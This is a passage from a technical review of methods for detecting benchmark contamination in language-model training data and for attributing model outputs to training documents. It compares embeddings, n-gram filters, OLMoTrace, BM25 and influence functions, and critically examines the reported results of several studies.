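Matches with higher cosine similarity were more likely to be duplicates. Below a cosine of about 0.35, under 1% of the judged matches were duplicates. The rate rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. So even among the closest matches, many were merely similar, and a cut-off at 0.8 would have discarded many real duplicates. These numbers apply only to this embedding model, because another model may give the same pair of texts a very different cosine.

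Spiesberger and colleagues also ran the confirmed pairs through published filters. GPT-3's 13-gram filter removed 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which probably removed some of the easiest matches, but that can't explain why the filters missed so many duplicates.

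Most of these duplicates aren't paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. They had a language model sort 2,350 confirmed pairs by type.

| How the training text relates to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
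| In another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| States the complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| States a more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| States a different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, so a programmer who can solve one can solve the other. But the two statements differ too much for a text-embedding model to reasonably be expected to match them. The figures of 76% and 100% therefore overstate how often the corpus contains a rewording of a test question, and some of what the n-gram filters missed is material they were never designed to detect.

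The judge's errors also matter. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that Gemini missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was more general, and 16.5% of such pairs for MBPP. They conclude that their estimates are lower bounds. This is less certain for the share of problems with at least one duplicate, because a single mistake is enough to count a problem as contaminated. Gemini accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match among 100 unrelated texts would be

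$$1-0.955^{100}\approx 0.99$$

The second judge should have removed many such errors. A 4.5% error rate also can't explain why about 40% of the randomly sampled MBPP matches were duplicates. Contamination of MBPP is clearly widespread, as expected for tasks as common as finding the volume of a sphere. However, the 100% figure deserves less weight than the 40% figure.

### Gains on questions that have no duplicate

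To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of each benchmark's questions (the seen half) and tested it on both halves. Some copies were exact, and language models generated the others. The generated MBPP copies had new wording and new Python solutions, while the generated MuSR copies told a new story built on the same or nearly the same logic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked reasoning for the training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the seen and unseen halves.

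| Training texts | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 46.4 | 36.9 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 48.4 / 43.4 |
| Synthetic duplicates | 87.5 / 87.9 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| Closest texts that were not duplicates | 65.3 to 68.6 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

The MuSR row for synthetic duplicates uses the most heavily altered stories, while the ZebraLogic row uses puzzles that were only paraphrased. The last row is evidence against treating embedding similarity as a measure of influence, because texts that were close to the questions but didn't duplicate them brought no clear gain and hurt performance on ZebraLogic.

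On MuSR, the model improved as much on the unseen questions as on the seen ones. It had apparently learned how to solve this type of mystery, perhaps with help from Claude's reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because scores on a related benchmark stayed flat. The evidence that it is shallow is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark. The MBPP duplicates also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which is further evidence against calling it shallow.

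Even a perfect search for duplicates would miss this effect, because fine-tuning raised the model's score on unseen questions that had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. In the older work, Yang and colleagues tested their models only on questions whose rewrites were in the training data, so part of those gains may have come from practice with the type of question.

In a second experiment with fewer duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed 500 MuSR duplicates into 9,500 ordinary examples, with four duplicates for each seen question. After ten passes through the data, they again tested the model on both seen and unseen questions.

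| Model | No duplicates | Synthetic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 52.5 / 51.0 | 69.4 / 62.4 | 75.5 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 60.4 / 59.0 | 73.6 / 68.9 | 99.2 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 62.3 / 63.3 | 77.6 / 74.7 | 100.0 / 75.0 |

The gap between seen and unseen questions shows how much a question gained from its own duplicates. After subtracting the gap in the clean run, exact copies added 23 to 32 points and synthetic duplicates added 3 to 6. With 125 questions in each half, a gap of 3 to 6 points could easily be noise. An influence method might therefore be right to score a question's own duplicate only slightly above the duplicates of other questions.

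Spiesberger and colleagues call four duplicates per 10,000 examples a realistic dose. They derive it from MBPP, where 40% of the top 0.1% of matches were duplicates. At that rate, the roughly 350 million texts in the search would contain about 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP problem. This is a large extrapolation from about 500 judged matches per problem, drawn equally from datasets of very different sizes. The experiment also duplicated 125 questions at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set, though the Olmo 3 search had found none.

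### Duplicates that rank low

The search covered only 1% of the pretraining data, so it could have missed duplicates. If the full data contains $m$ duplicates of a question, the chance that a random 1% sample includes none of them is $0.99^m$, which is 90% for 10 duplicates and 37% for 100. Finding no MuSR duplicates in the sample is therefore weak evidence that there are none in the full data.

The number of matches checked also affects how many duplicates are found. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but the judge found a duplicate for 75.9% when it read the top 100 matches. Spiesberger and colleagues expect that checking more matches would reveal more duplicates. Heavy paraphrases are especially likely to rank below the cutoff. So are questions restated inside long passages, because one vector for the whole passage can fail to capture a single sentence.

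The rates by similarity level aren't enough to determine how many such duplicates exist, because they give the share of judged matches at each level that were duplicates, not the share of all duplicates that fall at that level. Even a tiny rate can mean many duplicates when it applies to nearly the whole corpus. If one in a million of the 350 million texts below the cut duplicated a question, the list would miss about 350 duplicates of that question. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, someone would have to judge about 3 million randomly chosen texts for each question and find no duplicates.

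Testing a detector on planted rewrites takes less work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses n-grams and embeddings to select candidates for a language-model judge. Each embedding represents part of a text, which should help find questions inside long passages. To test the pipeline, the developers created over 10,000 variants of questions from two benchmarks, ranging from cropped text to paraphrases, translations and abstract versions. They mixed these with a similar number of uncontaminated texts on the same subjects. The judge identified 87.5% of the variants from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It wrongly flagged only one uncontaminated text.

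The pipeline then removed 20,671 samples from the real post-training data, about 0.09% of the total, and these matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions checked. These figures imply a total of about 23 million samples, so the test may overstate how many rewrites the pipeline finds in the real data, as with the small candidate pools in FTRACE.

### Near-synonyms in a trillion-word search

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches an entire corpus, rather than a sample or a short list, for phrases that resemble a query word by word. It compares words by their vectors, so "gold" can match "silver" and "medalist" can match "medallist". The difficulty is the number of combinations. If each word in a ten-word phrase has 20 possible substitutes, there are about 10 trillion versions to look up.

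The program avoids most of them by building phrases from left to right:

1. List the words and short phrases that resemble the first word of the query.
2. Look each one up in a sorted index of the corpus, and discard any that do not occur.
3. Extend the remaining phrases with possible matches for the next word, and discard those that do not occur.
4. Repeat to the end of the query.

If a two-word sequence does not appear in the corpus, the program skips all longer phrases that start with it. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

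For a phrase of the same length as the query, with $c_i$ for the cosine between the words in position $i$, the similarity score is

$$1-\log_\beta\Big(1+\sum_i\big(\beta^{\,1-c_i}-1\big)\Big),\qquad \beta=10^4$$

The score is close to the lowest cosine between paired words. "Bronze medals" scores 0.62 against "gold medal" because "bronze" and "gold" have a cosine of 0.63. A missing or extra word lowers the score, though only slightly for words such as "the". The formula suits light rewording. If every word in a ten-word phrase is replaced by one that has a cosine of 0.85 with the original, the phrase scores 0.63. With cosines of 0.80 it scores 0.57, below the 0.6 cut-off that Yoneda and colleagues used to look for contamination.

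They checked 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, dividing each question into overlapping runs of ten tokens. A question counted as contaminated if at least 80% of its runs had a match somewhere in the corpus. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and the soft search flagged 36 more. The researchers inspected all 36:

- 18 were rewordings, some as slight as an added comma.
- 11 used the same template with different numbers, such as a puzzle about two numbers whose sum is 139 instead of 25.
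- 7 were false alarms.

Only the first 18 cases, or 0.7% of the questions, keep the meaning of the original. This is far below the rates for Olmo 3, but the two studies hardly conflict, because they used different benchmarks and corpora, and Spiesberger and colleagues counted problems that share only an algorithm. Yoneda and colleagues note that their method can't match phrases of several words with a single term, such as "United States" with "U.S.", so it would also miss "the Aloha State" for "Hawaii". The 18 cases therefore show how much near-synonyms add to an exact search, but the number of heavy paraphrases remains unknown.

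### Paraphrases that embeddings do detect

The most direct evidence in favour of embeddings comes from an experiment with known leaks. Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, took 1,000 MMLU test questions and paraphrased each three times. They mixed different combinations of the paraphrases and exact copies into about 100,000 fine-tuning examples and trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on the result for two epochs. Then they measured how densely the training texts surrounded each question in embedding space. With $n$ training texts $x$, the density at a question $q$ is

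$$\text{density}(q)=\frac1n\sum_x K_h(x,q)$$

The kernel $K_h$ gives nearby texts more weight, and the bandwidth $h$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Adding paraphrases raised both the density around the leaked questions and the model's accuracy on them. The density also predicted accuracy, even though Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated it without using the model's outputs or the correct answers. They also tried vectors from Llama 2's own hidden states and found no significant difference from an ordinary embedding model in these small experiments.

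Exact copies separated the leaked questions from the others much more clearly than paraphrases did. The kernel helps to explain why. For vectors of length 1, the usual Gaussian kernel is

$$K_h(x,q)=e^{-(1-\cos(x,q))/h^2}$$

With a bandwidth of 0.1, an exact copy has a weight of 1, a paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.95 has a weight of 0.007, and one with a similarity of 0.90 has a weight of 0.00005. A wider bandwidth of 0.5 raises the weight of the 0.95 paraphrase to 0.82, but it also gives an unrelated text with a similarity of 0.2 a weight of 0.04. The combined weight of 100,000 such unrelated texts would be more than a thousand times that of three paraphrases.

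The experiment shows that paraphrases shift the average density of a group of questions that the researchers had deliberately leaked. Identifying an individual leaked question, or the text that leaked it, is harder. The signal was also less consistent in pretraining data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided the Pile into about 3.5 billion segments and studied Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on it. The model predicted random training passages better when their nearest neighbours were closer. For MMLU questions, density was not a reliable guide to how well the model predicted the question, although the model predicted the correct answers slightly better for questions in denser regions.

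Kirchenbauer and colleagues also dispute how much leaks inflate scores in practice. They warn that score increases as large as those Yang and colleagues reported may require many more repetitions than expected, and that suspected contamination alone is no reason to dismiss a model's results entirely, at least for models of about 7 billion parameters.

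## How far lexical, embedding and gradient rankings agree

Someone tracing an ordinary answer from a chat model usually has no labels for the right training documents, unlike a researcher who has planted a text. Researchers can still trace the same answer with several methods and compare the top-ranked documents. If the rankings largely agreed, a method that needs little compute could replace one that needs much more.

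### Exact spans in OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, traces answers by their exact wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in about 4.5 seconds per answer:

1. Find every span of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. Discard any span that lies inside a longer match. No span may run past a full stop or a line break.
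2. Keep the spans with the longest and rarest wording, one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans into a single highlight, and rank the fetched documents by BM25 against the prompt and answer.

The search is fast because the index sorts every position in the training data by the text that starts there. To find the longest match starting at a given word in the answer, the program looks up where the text from that word onwards would fall in that order. One lookup is enough because the longest match must start at one of the two neighbouring entries.

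Step 1 excludes even light paraphrases. If the answer is "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" and the training data contains that exact sentence, the whole sentence is the only span left, so OLMoTrace fetches only documents that contain all of it. A document that says "Barack Obama's place of birth is Hawaii" would rank high in an ordinary BM25 search, but here BM25 ranks only documents that the exact search has already fetched.

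*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the highlights can also mislead, because merging can produce a highlighted passage that occurs nowhere in the training data. If one document contains "Barack Obama was born in" and another contains "born in Hawaii", the merged highlight covers "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", which neither document states.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it, although they chose the method because they assumed that documents that share words with the answer are likely to have influenced it. In 98 test conversations, a language-model judge rated 63% of the top documents as relevant to the topic.

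Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested how well OLMoTrace could find the originals of altered code fragments among 100,000 files. They altered the fragments by replacing some of the names that occurred more than twice with random strings. The table gives MRR, on a scale from 0 to 100, for OLMoTrace and their own two-stage method.

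| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

Gurioli and colleagues explain that every replaced name interrupts a match. A long fragment therefore breaks into short pieces, many of which also occur in other files. Renaming is surely part of the reason, but code is also full of line breaks and full stops, which end a span even in an unaltered fragment. They report OLMoTrace's scores only for altered code, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from renaming.

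### BM25 against influence functions

Anders and colleagues asked whether a tool like OLMoTrace would return different documents if it used influence functions. They had six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters continue 100 opening phrases, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually". For each continuation, they ranked the same 100,000 web documents by BM25 and by influence, estimated with EK-FAC.

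They measure agreement at depth $d$, the share of documents that the two top-$d$ lists have in common. Suppose BM25 ranks four documents in the order A, B, C, D, and influence ranks them C, A, D, B.

| Depth | BM25's list | Influence's list | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | C, A | 1/2 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C, A, D | 2/3 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | C, A, D, B | 1 |

The two lists can also have different lengths, and then the overlap depends on which method supplies the shorter list. The top two by influence, C and A, are both in BM25's top three, but only A from BM25's top two is in the top three by influence.

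The next table gives the results for OLMo2-1B, along with the share that two unrelated rankings would have in common on average.

| Comparison | Result | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Both top 100s | 11% | 0.1% |
| Both top 100s, influence without the Hessian | 1% | 0.1% |
| BM25's top 100 in influence's top 1,000 | 34% | 1% |
| Influence's top 100 in BM25's top 1,000 | 28% | 1% |
| BM25's top 100 in influence's top 20,000 | about 80% | 20% |
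| Influence's top 100 in BM25's top 20,000 | about 65% | 20% |

The BM25 and influence-function rankings are clearly related, but they share only 11 of their top 100 documents. BM25's top documents rank higher by influence than the top influence documents rank by BM25. One plausible reason is that a document containing many of the answer's rare words usually helps a model predict the answer, but a document can also help without containing them. Some documents that help without sharing those words may be paraphrases, but Anders and colleagues didn't measure this.

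They conclude from the Hessian results that better estimates of influence agree more with BM25. This may be right, but it doesn't mean influence depends mostly on shared words. Without the Hessian, documents with large gradients may have pushed other documents down the ranking. Some of the added agreement could also arise because the inverse Hessian resembles BM25's word weights.

Agreement between the BM25 and influence rankings varied greatly between prompts. The two methods' top three documents were very similar for "Renewable energy sources include" but not at all similar for "If you look closely, you will notice". BM25 had distinctive words to match in the first prompt but almost none in the second. For a prompt about opening a locked door, a document about Scrum, a way of managing projects, ranked third by BM25 and 9,772nd by influence.

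The study is limited evidence about reworded sources. A random sample of 100,000 documents would rarely include the text from which a model learned a particular phrase, so the rankings mostly sort background material. The researchers ranked documents by the size of their influence, whatever its direction, so a text that made the answer less likely could also rank near the top. They expected embedding methods to do better than BM25, but excluded them because they would need too much computation for a system like OLMoTrace. An embedding search might recover some of the influential documents that BM25 ranks low, but this experiment didn't test that.

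### Twelve methods and three kinds of agreement

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods, including embeddings, and sorted them by the information each one uses.

| Source of information | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | raw, normalised, adjusted for the Adam optimizer, adjusted by the inverse Hessian |
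| The model's internal states | last token's final-layer vector, average of the final-layer vectors, attention patterns |
| Text embeddings | two embedding models with 8 billion parameters each |
| Word overlap | BM25, TF-IDF, Jaccard similarity (shared words as a fraction of all words in either text) |

They fine-tuned seven base models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and the fact-tracing data from DATE-LM. For each of the 35 resulting models, they applied all the methods to 1,000 random training examples and measured agreement in three ways.

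Representational alignment asks whether two methods treat the same training examples as similar to each other. Let $K_{ab}$ be the similarity of examples $a$ and $b$ according to one method, and $L_{ab}$ their similarity according to another. The main measure is in effect the cosine of the two tables:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}L_{ab}^2}}$$

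Functional alignment is the correlation between two methods' complete rankings for a query. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Cross-method predictability measures how well one method's scores predict which of two examples another method will rank higher. For each query, the researchers drew 2,000 random pairs of examples and fitted a simple statistical model on 80% of them, with the difference between the first method's scores as its input. They then measured its accuracy on the remaining pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

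Methods that use the same source of information mostly treated the same examples as similar. Gradient and text-embedding rankings had a negligible correlation. Predictability was consistently above 75% only between methods that share a source. Among methods with different sources, it exceeded 65% only when a word-overlap method was paired with a text embedding. The pattern was broadly the same for all models and tasks.

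Even the 65% may overstate how well ordinary word matching agrees with embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth represent each text by its BM25 scores against all the training examples, and treat two texts as similar if their lists of scores are similar. The Aloha State sentence could therefore score well for a query about Hawaii if other training texts use both names, whereas a direct BM25 search would only count words that the query and the sentence share.

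They also argue that two methods with low rank correlation may still agree on which of two examples matters more, so that one could replace the other in some uses. Their set-up gives a less encouraging explanation. The statistical model has a single input and no constant term, so in practice all it can learn is whether to follow the other method's order or reverse it. If two methods order a share $p$ of the pairs the same way, its accuracy is about $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Kendall's $\tau$, one of the rank correlations in the study, equals $2p-1$ when there are no ties, which gives

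$$\text{accuracy}\approx\frac{1+|\tau|}{2}$$

Suppose two methods agree on 75% of the pairs for one query and on 25% for another. The correlations are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero, but the statistical model's accuracy is 75% both times because it reverses the order for the second query. High predictability with a low average correlation therefore suggests that the direction of the relationship varies by query. Anyone substituting the method that needs less compute for the other would have to know the direction for each query, which requires some scores from the method being replaced.

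The negligible correlation is consistent with the 11% overlap that Anders and colleagues found. They compared BM25 with influence functions and looked mainly at the top of the list. Eleven shared documents in the top 100 would hardly affect a correlation over 100,000 ranks.

### Where the rankings part

Schoenegger and Roth read the five nearest training examples under four of the methods (BM25, raw gradients, the last token's vector and one text embedding) to see why methods disagree. Three conditions recur in their notes.

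| Condition | Effect on the rankings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared templates | BM25 favours texts with the same stock phrases | For a mathematics problem, BM25 chose solutions with identical introductions and no obvious link to the problem |
| Same structure in other words | Gradients and embeddings can match texts that BM25 misses | Gradients matched a solution that split its problem into subproblems with others that did the same |
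| Same behaviour on unrelated topics | Gradients, internal states and embeddings group texts that share no subject | Refusals of unsafe requests appeared beside answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date |

These conditions explain some disagreements but don't show how common each one is. The researchers read 60 comparisons, all from Olmo 3 models, and chose cases where two methods' lists overlapped the most or the least. Templates also affected the embedding model's matches. Many of the mathematics prompts describe an invented person, and several of the matches described similar people.

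None of the three conditions is the same as paraphrase. Two solutions that break a problem into steps share a method, and two refusals share a behaviour, but the texts in each pair don't restate each other.

Disagreement doesn't show which method is right, because neither study removed the top documents and retrained a model. Two rankings may differ because one finds passages that state the answer and the other finds passages that influenced it. Agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is correct either, since BM25 and an embedding model could both give a high rank to a sentence denying that Obama was born in Hawaii.

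In experiments with known answers, which method does better depends on the task. Sindlinger and colleagues found that BM25, besides succeeding on reflexive pronouns, matched the best influence method on question structure. It did worse on the other two grammatical phenomena and on facts, where it effectively just searched for the name in the answer.

How a method combines its scores can also matter as much as the type of method. In one test by Yu and colleagues, the training data included misleading documents only 12 tokens long. Using the log-odds loss, they scored each document by the dot product of gradients, token by token. Averaging over the tokens found 5% of the right documents, while summing found 85%, because averaging favoured the short texts. A study that compared BM25 with only one of these versions could reach opposite conclusions about gradients, depending on which version it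 used.

### Filtering with one method and ranking with another

To save computation, Anders and colleagues suggest fetching candidates with BM25 and then ranking them by influence. They estimate that scoring a billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips about 20 days.

One test of agreement between BM25 and influence rankings mixed the top 100 documents from one method with 100 random documents, then scored them all with the other method. The AUC is roughly the chance that a top document outscores a random one. It was 0.83 when influence scored BM25's top documents, and 0.63 when BM25 scored influence's top documents, which is not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

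The paper treats 0.83 as support for starting with BM25, but it shows only that the documents BM25 finds usually also score high on influence. The lower figure matters more because it bears on how many influential documents the BM25 filter keeps. Based on the overlaps for OLMo2-1B, a list of BM25's top 1,000 candidates would miss 72% of the top 100 documents ranked by influence. Extending the list to 20,000 documents, a fifth of the collection, would still miss about 35%.

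Schoenegger and Roth recommend filtering documents with the same kind of information that the final method uses, such as a simple gradient score before a Hessian-based one. This should discard fewer influential documents than mixing kinds of information, but it still requires computing a gradient for every document in the corpus.

Gurioli and colleagues use an embedding model to pick the 100 most similar files, then rank them with an older technique called Winnowing. Winnowing turns short runs of characters into numbers, keeps a sample of these as a fingerprint, and compares the fingerprints of two files. Changing a name affects only the runs that include it, so the rest can still match.

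| Candidates from the embedding search | Original on the list | MRR after ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 74.8% | 70.8 |
| 50 | 77.2% | 71.6 |
| 100 | 79.4% | 71.8 |
| 200 | 81.6% | 71.7 |

With a list of 100 candidates, the original was missing for about a fifth of the fragments, many of which were very short. A longer list included more originals but didn't improve the final ranking, so the second stage has limits of its own. It would probably do badly on heavily reworded prose, where few runs of characters survive. The researchers left out heavier rewrites of code because a fragment rewritten that much may have no single identifiable source.

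*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) widens a word-based search. It uses the same kind of index as OLMoTrace, but first uses a language model to add synonyms and related terms, which might include "the Aloha State" for a query about Hawaii. On a standard set of 301 search queries, the original key terms could reach an average of 70% of the relevant documents, and the expanded terms 85%. For the hardest tenth of the queries, expansion raised the average from 16% to 45%.

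However, the expanded terms matched an average of 3.8 million documents per query, which later filters reduced to 1,000. That shorter list contained 39% of the relevant documents, compared with 35% for plain BM25 and 38% for BM25 with the same added terms, so the terms seem to account for most of the small gain. Ruckdeschel and colleagues tested ordinary search rather than attribution, but their expansion step could help a filter find renamed people and places it would otherwise miss.

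A researcher can keep the top documents from both methods instead of using one to filter the other. For OLMo2-1B, combining the two top-100 lists would give 189 documents. This keeps everything on both lists but nearly doubles the reading. The mixed results of Akyürek and colleagues' combined method suggest that merging the scores into one is riskier.

### Training an embedding to predict influence

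Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, trained an embedding model to predict influence instead of similarity of meaning. Their method, AirRep, starts from GTE-Small, a text-embedding model with about 30 million parameters:

1. Draw 10,000 random sets of 1,000 training examples each.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of a small language model on each set, and measure its loss on test examples.
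3. Adjust the embedding model so that, for each test example, sets that led to a lower loss get a higher score.

The score of a set $S$ for a test example $x$ is a weighted sum of dot products between embeddings, written $e$:

$$f(x,S)=\sum_{z\in S}\alpha_z\,e(x)\cdot e(z),\qquad \alpha_z=\frac{e^{|e(x)\cdot e(z)|}}{\sum_{z'\in S}e^{|e(x)\cdot e(z')|}}$$

The weights $\alpha_z$ let a few relevant examples count for more than hundreds of irrelevant ones. Because the labels come from actual training runs, AirRep doesn't depend on the approximations behind influence functions.

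Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 100 new random sets from each of four datasets and compared the predicted order of the sets with their order by measured loss. The table gives the average rank correlation, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AirRep | 26.2 |
| LoGRA (compressed influence functions) | 18.5 |
| TracIn | 11.3 |
| TF-IDF | 10.0 |
| GTE-Small before the extra training | 7.7 |
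| Last-layer hidden states | 3.9 |

AirRep is also about 80 times faster than LoGRA once trained. Counting the compute used for training, it takes less compute overall after about 475,000 examples. But a correlation of 0.26 leaves most of the order unexplained, partly because fine-tuning is itself noisy. The advantage is also smaller for tracing a single document, because the weights have no effect on a set of one. A version of AirRep trained without them scored 19.8, only slightly above LoGRA.

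This training does not teach AirRep to recognise paraphrases. Each set contains a thousand examples, so the others can easily mask the effect of one restatement of a fact on the loss. The proportion of examples from a useful task probably matters far more. AirRep's other results are consistent with this. On a collection of 66 language tasks, its top-ranked training example came from the same task as the test example 86% of the time, compared with 51% for GTE-Small. GTE-Small did better at matching safe responses with safe ones and unsafe with unsafe, scoring 91% against AirRep's 87%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lack of harmful text in AirRep's training data. They tested AirRep only on fine-tuning, not on pretraining.

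Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, avoid the thousands of training runs by training an embedding model to reproduce the cosine similarity between gradients. In DATE-LM's task of finding examples with a swapped entity, the model's top 50 results contained 46% of the right examples, compared with 28% for the same model before this training, 35% for BM25 and 50% for LESS, a gradient method. Training on gradient rankings doesn't show the model which rankings are wrong, so if the gradients rank a paraphrase low, the model probably will too. Kachler and colleagues also report that its accuracy drops significantly on types of data absent from its training, and they recommend computing the gradients directly when the data could come from any source.
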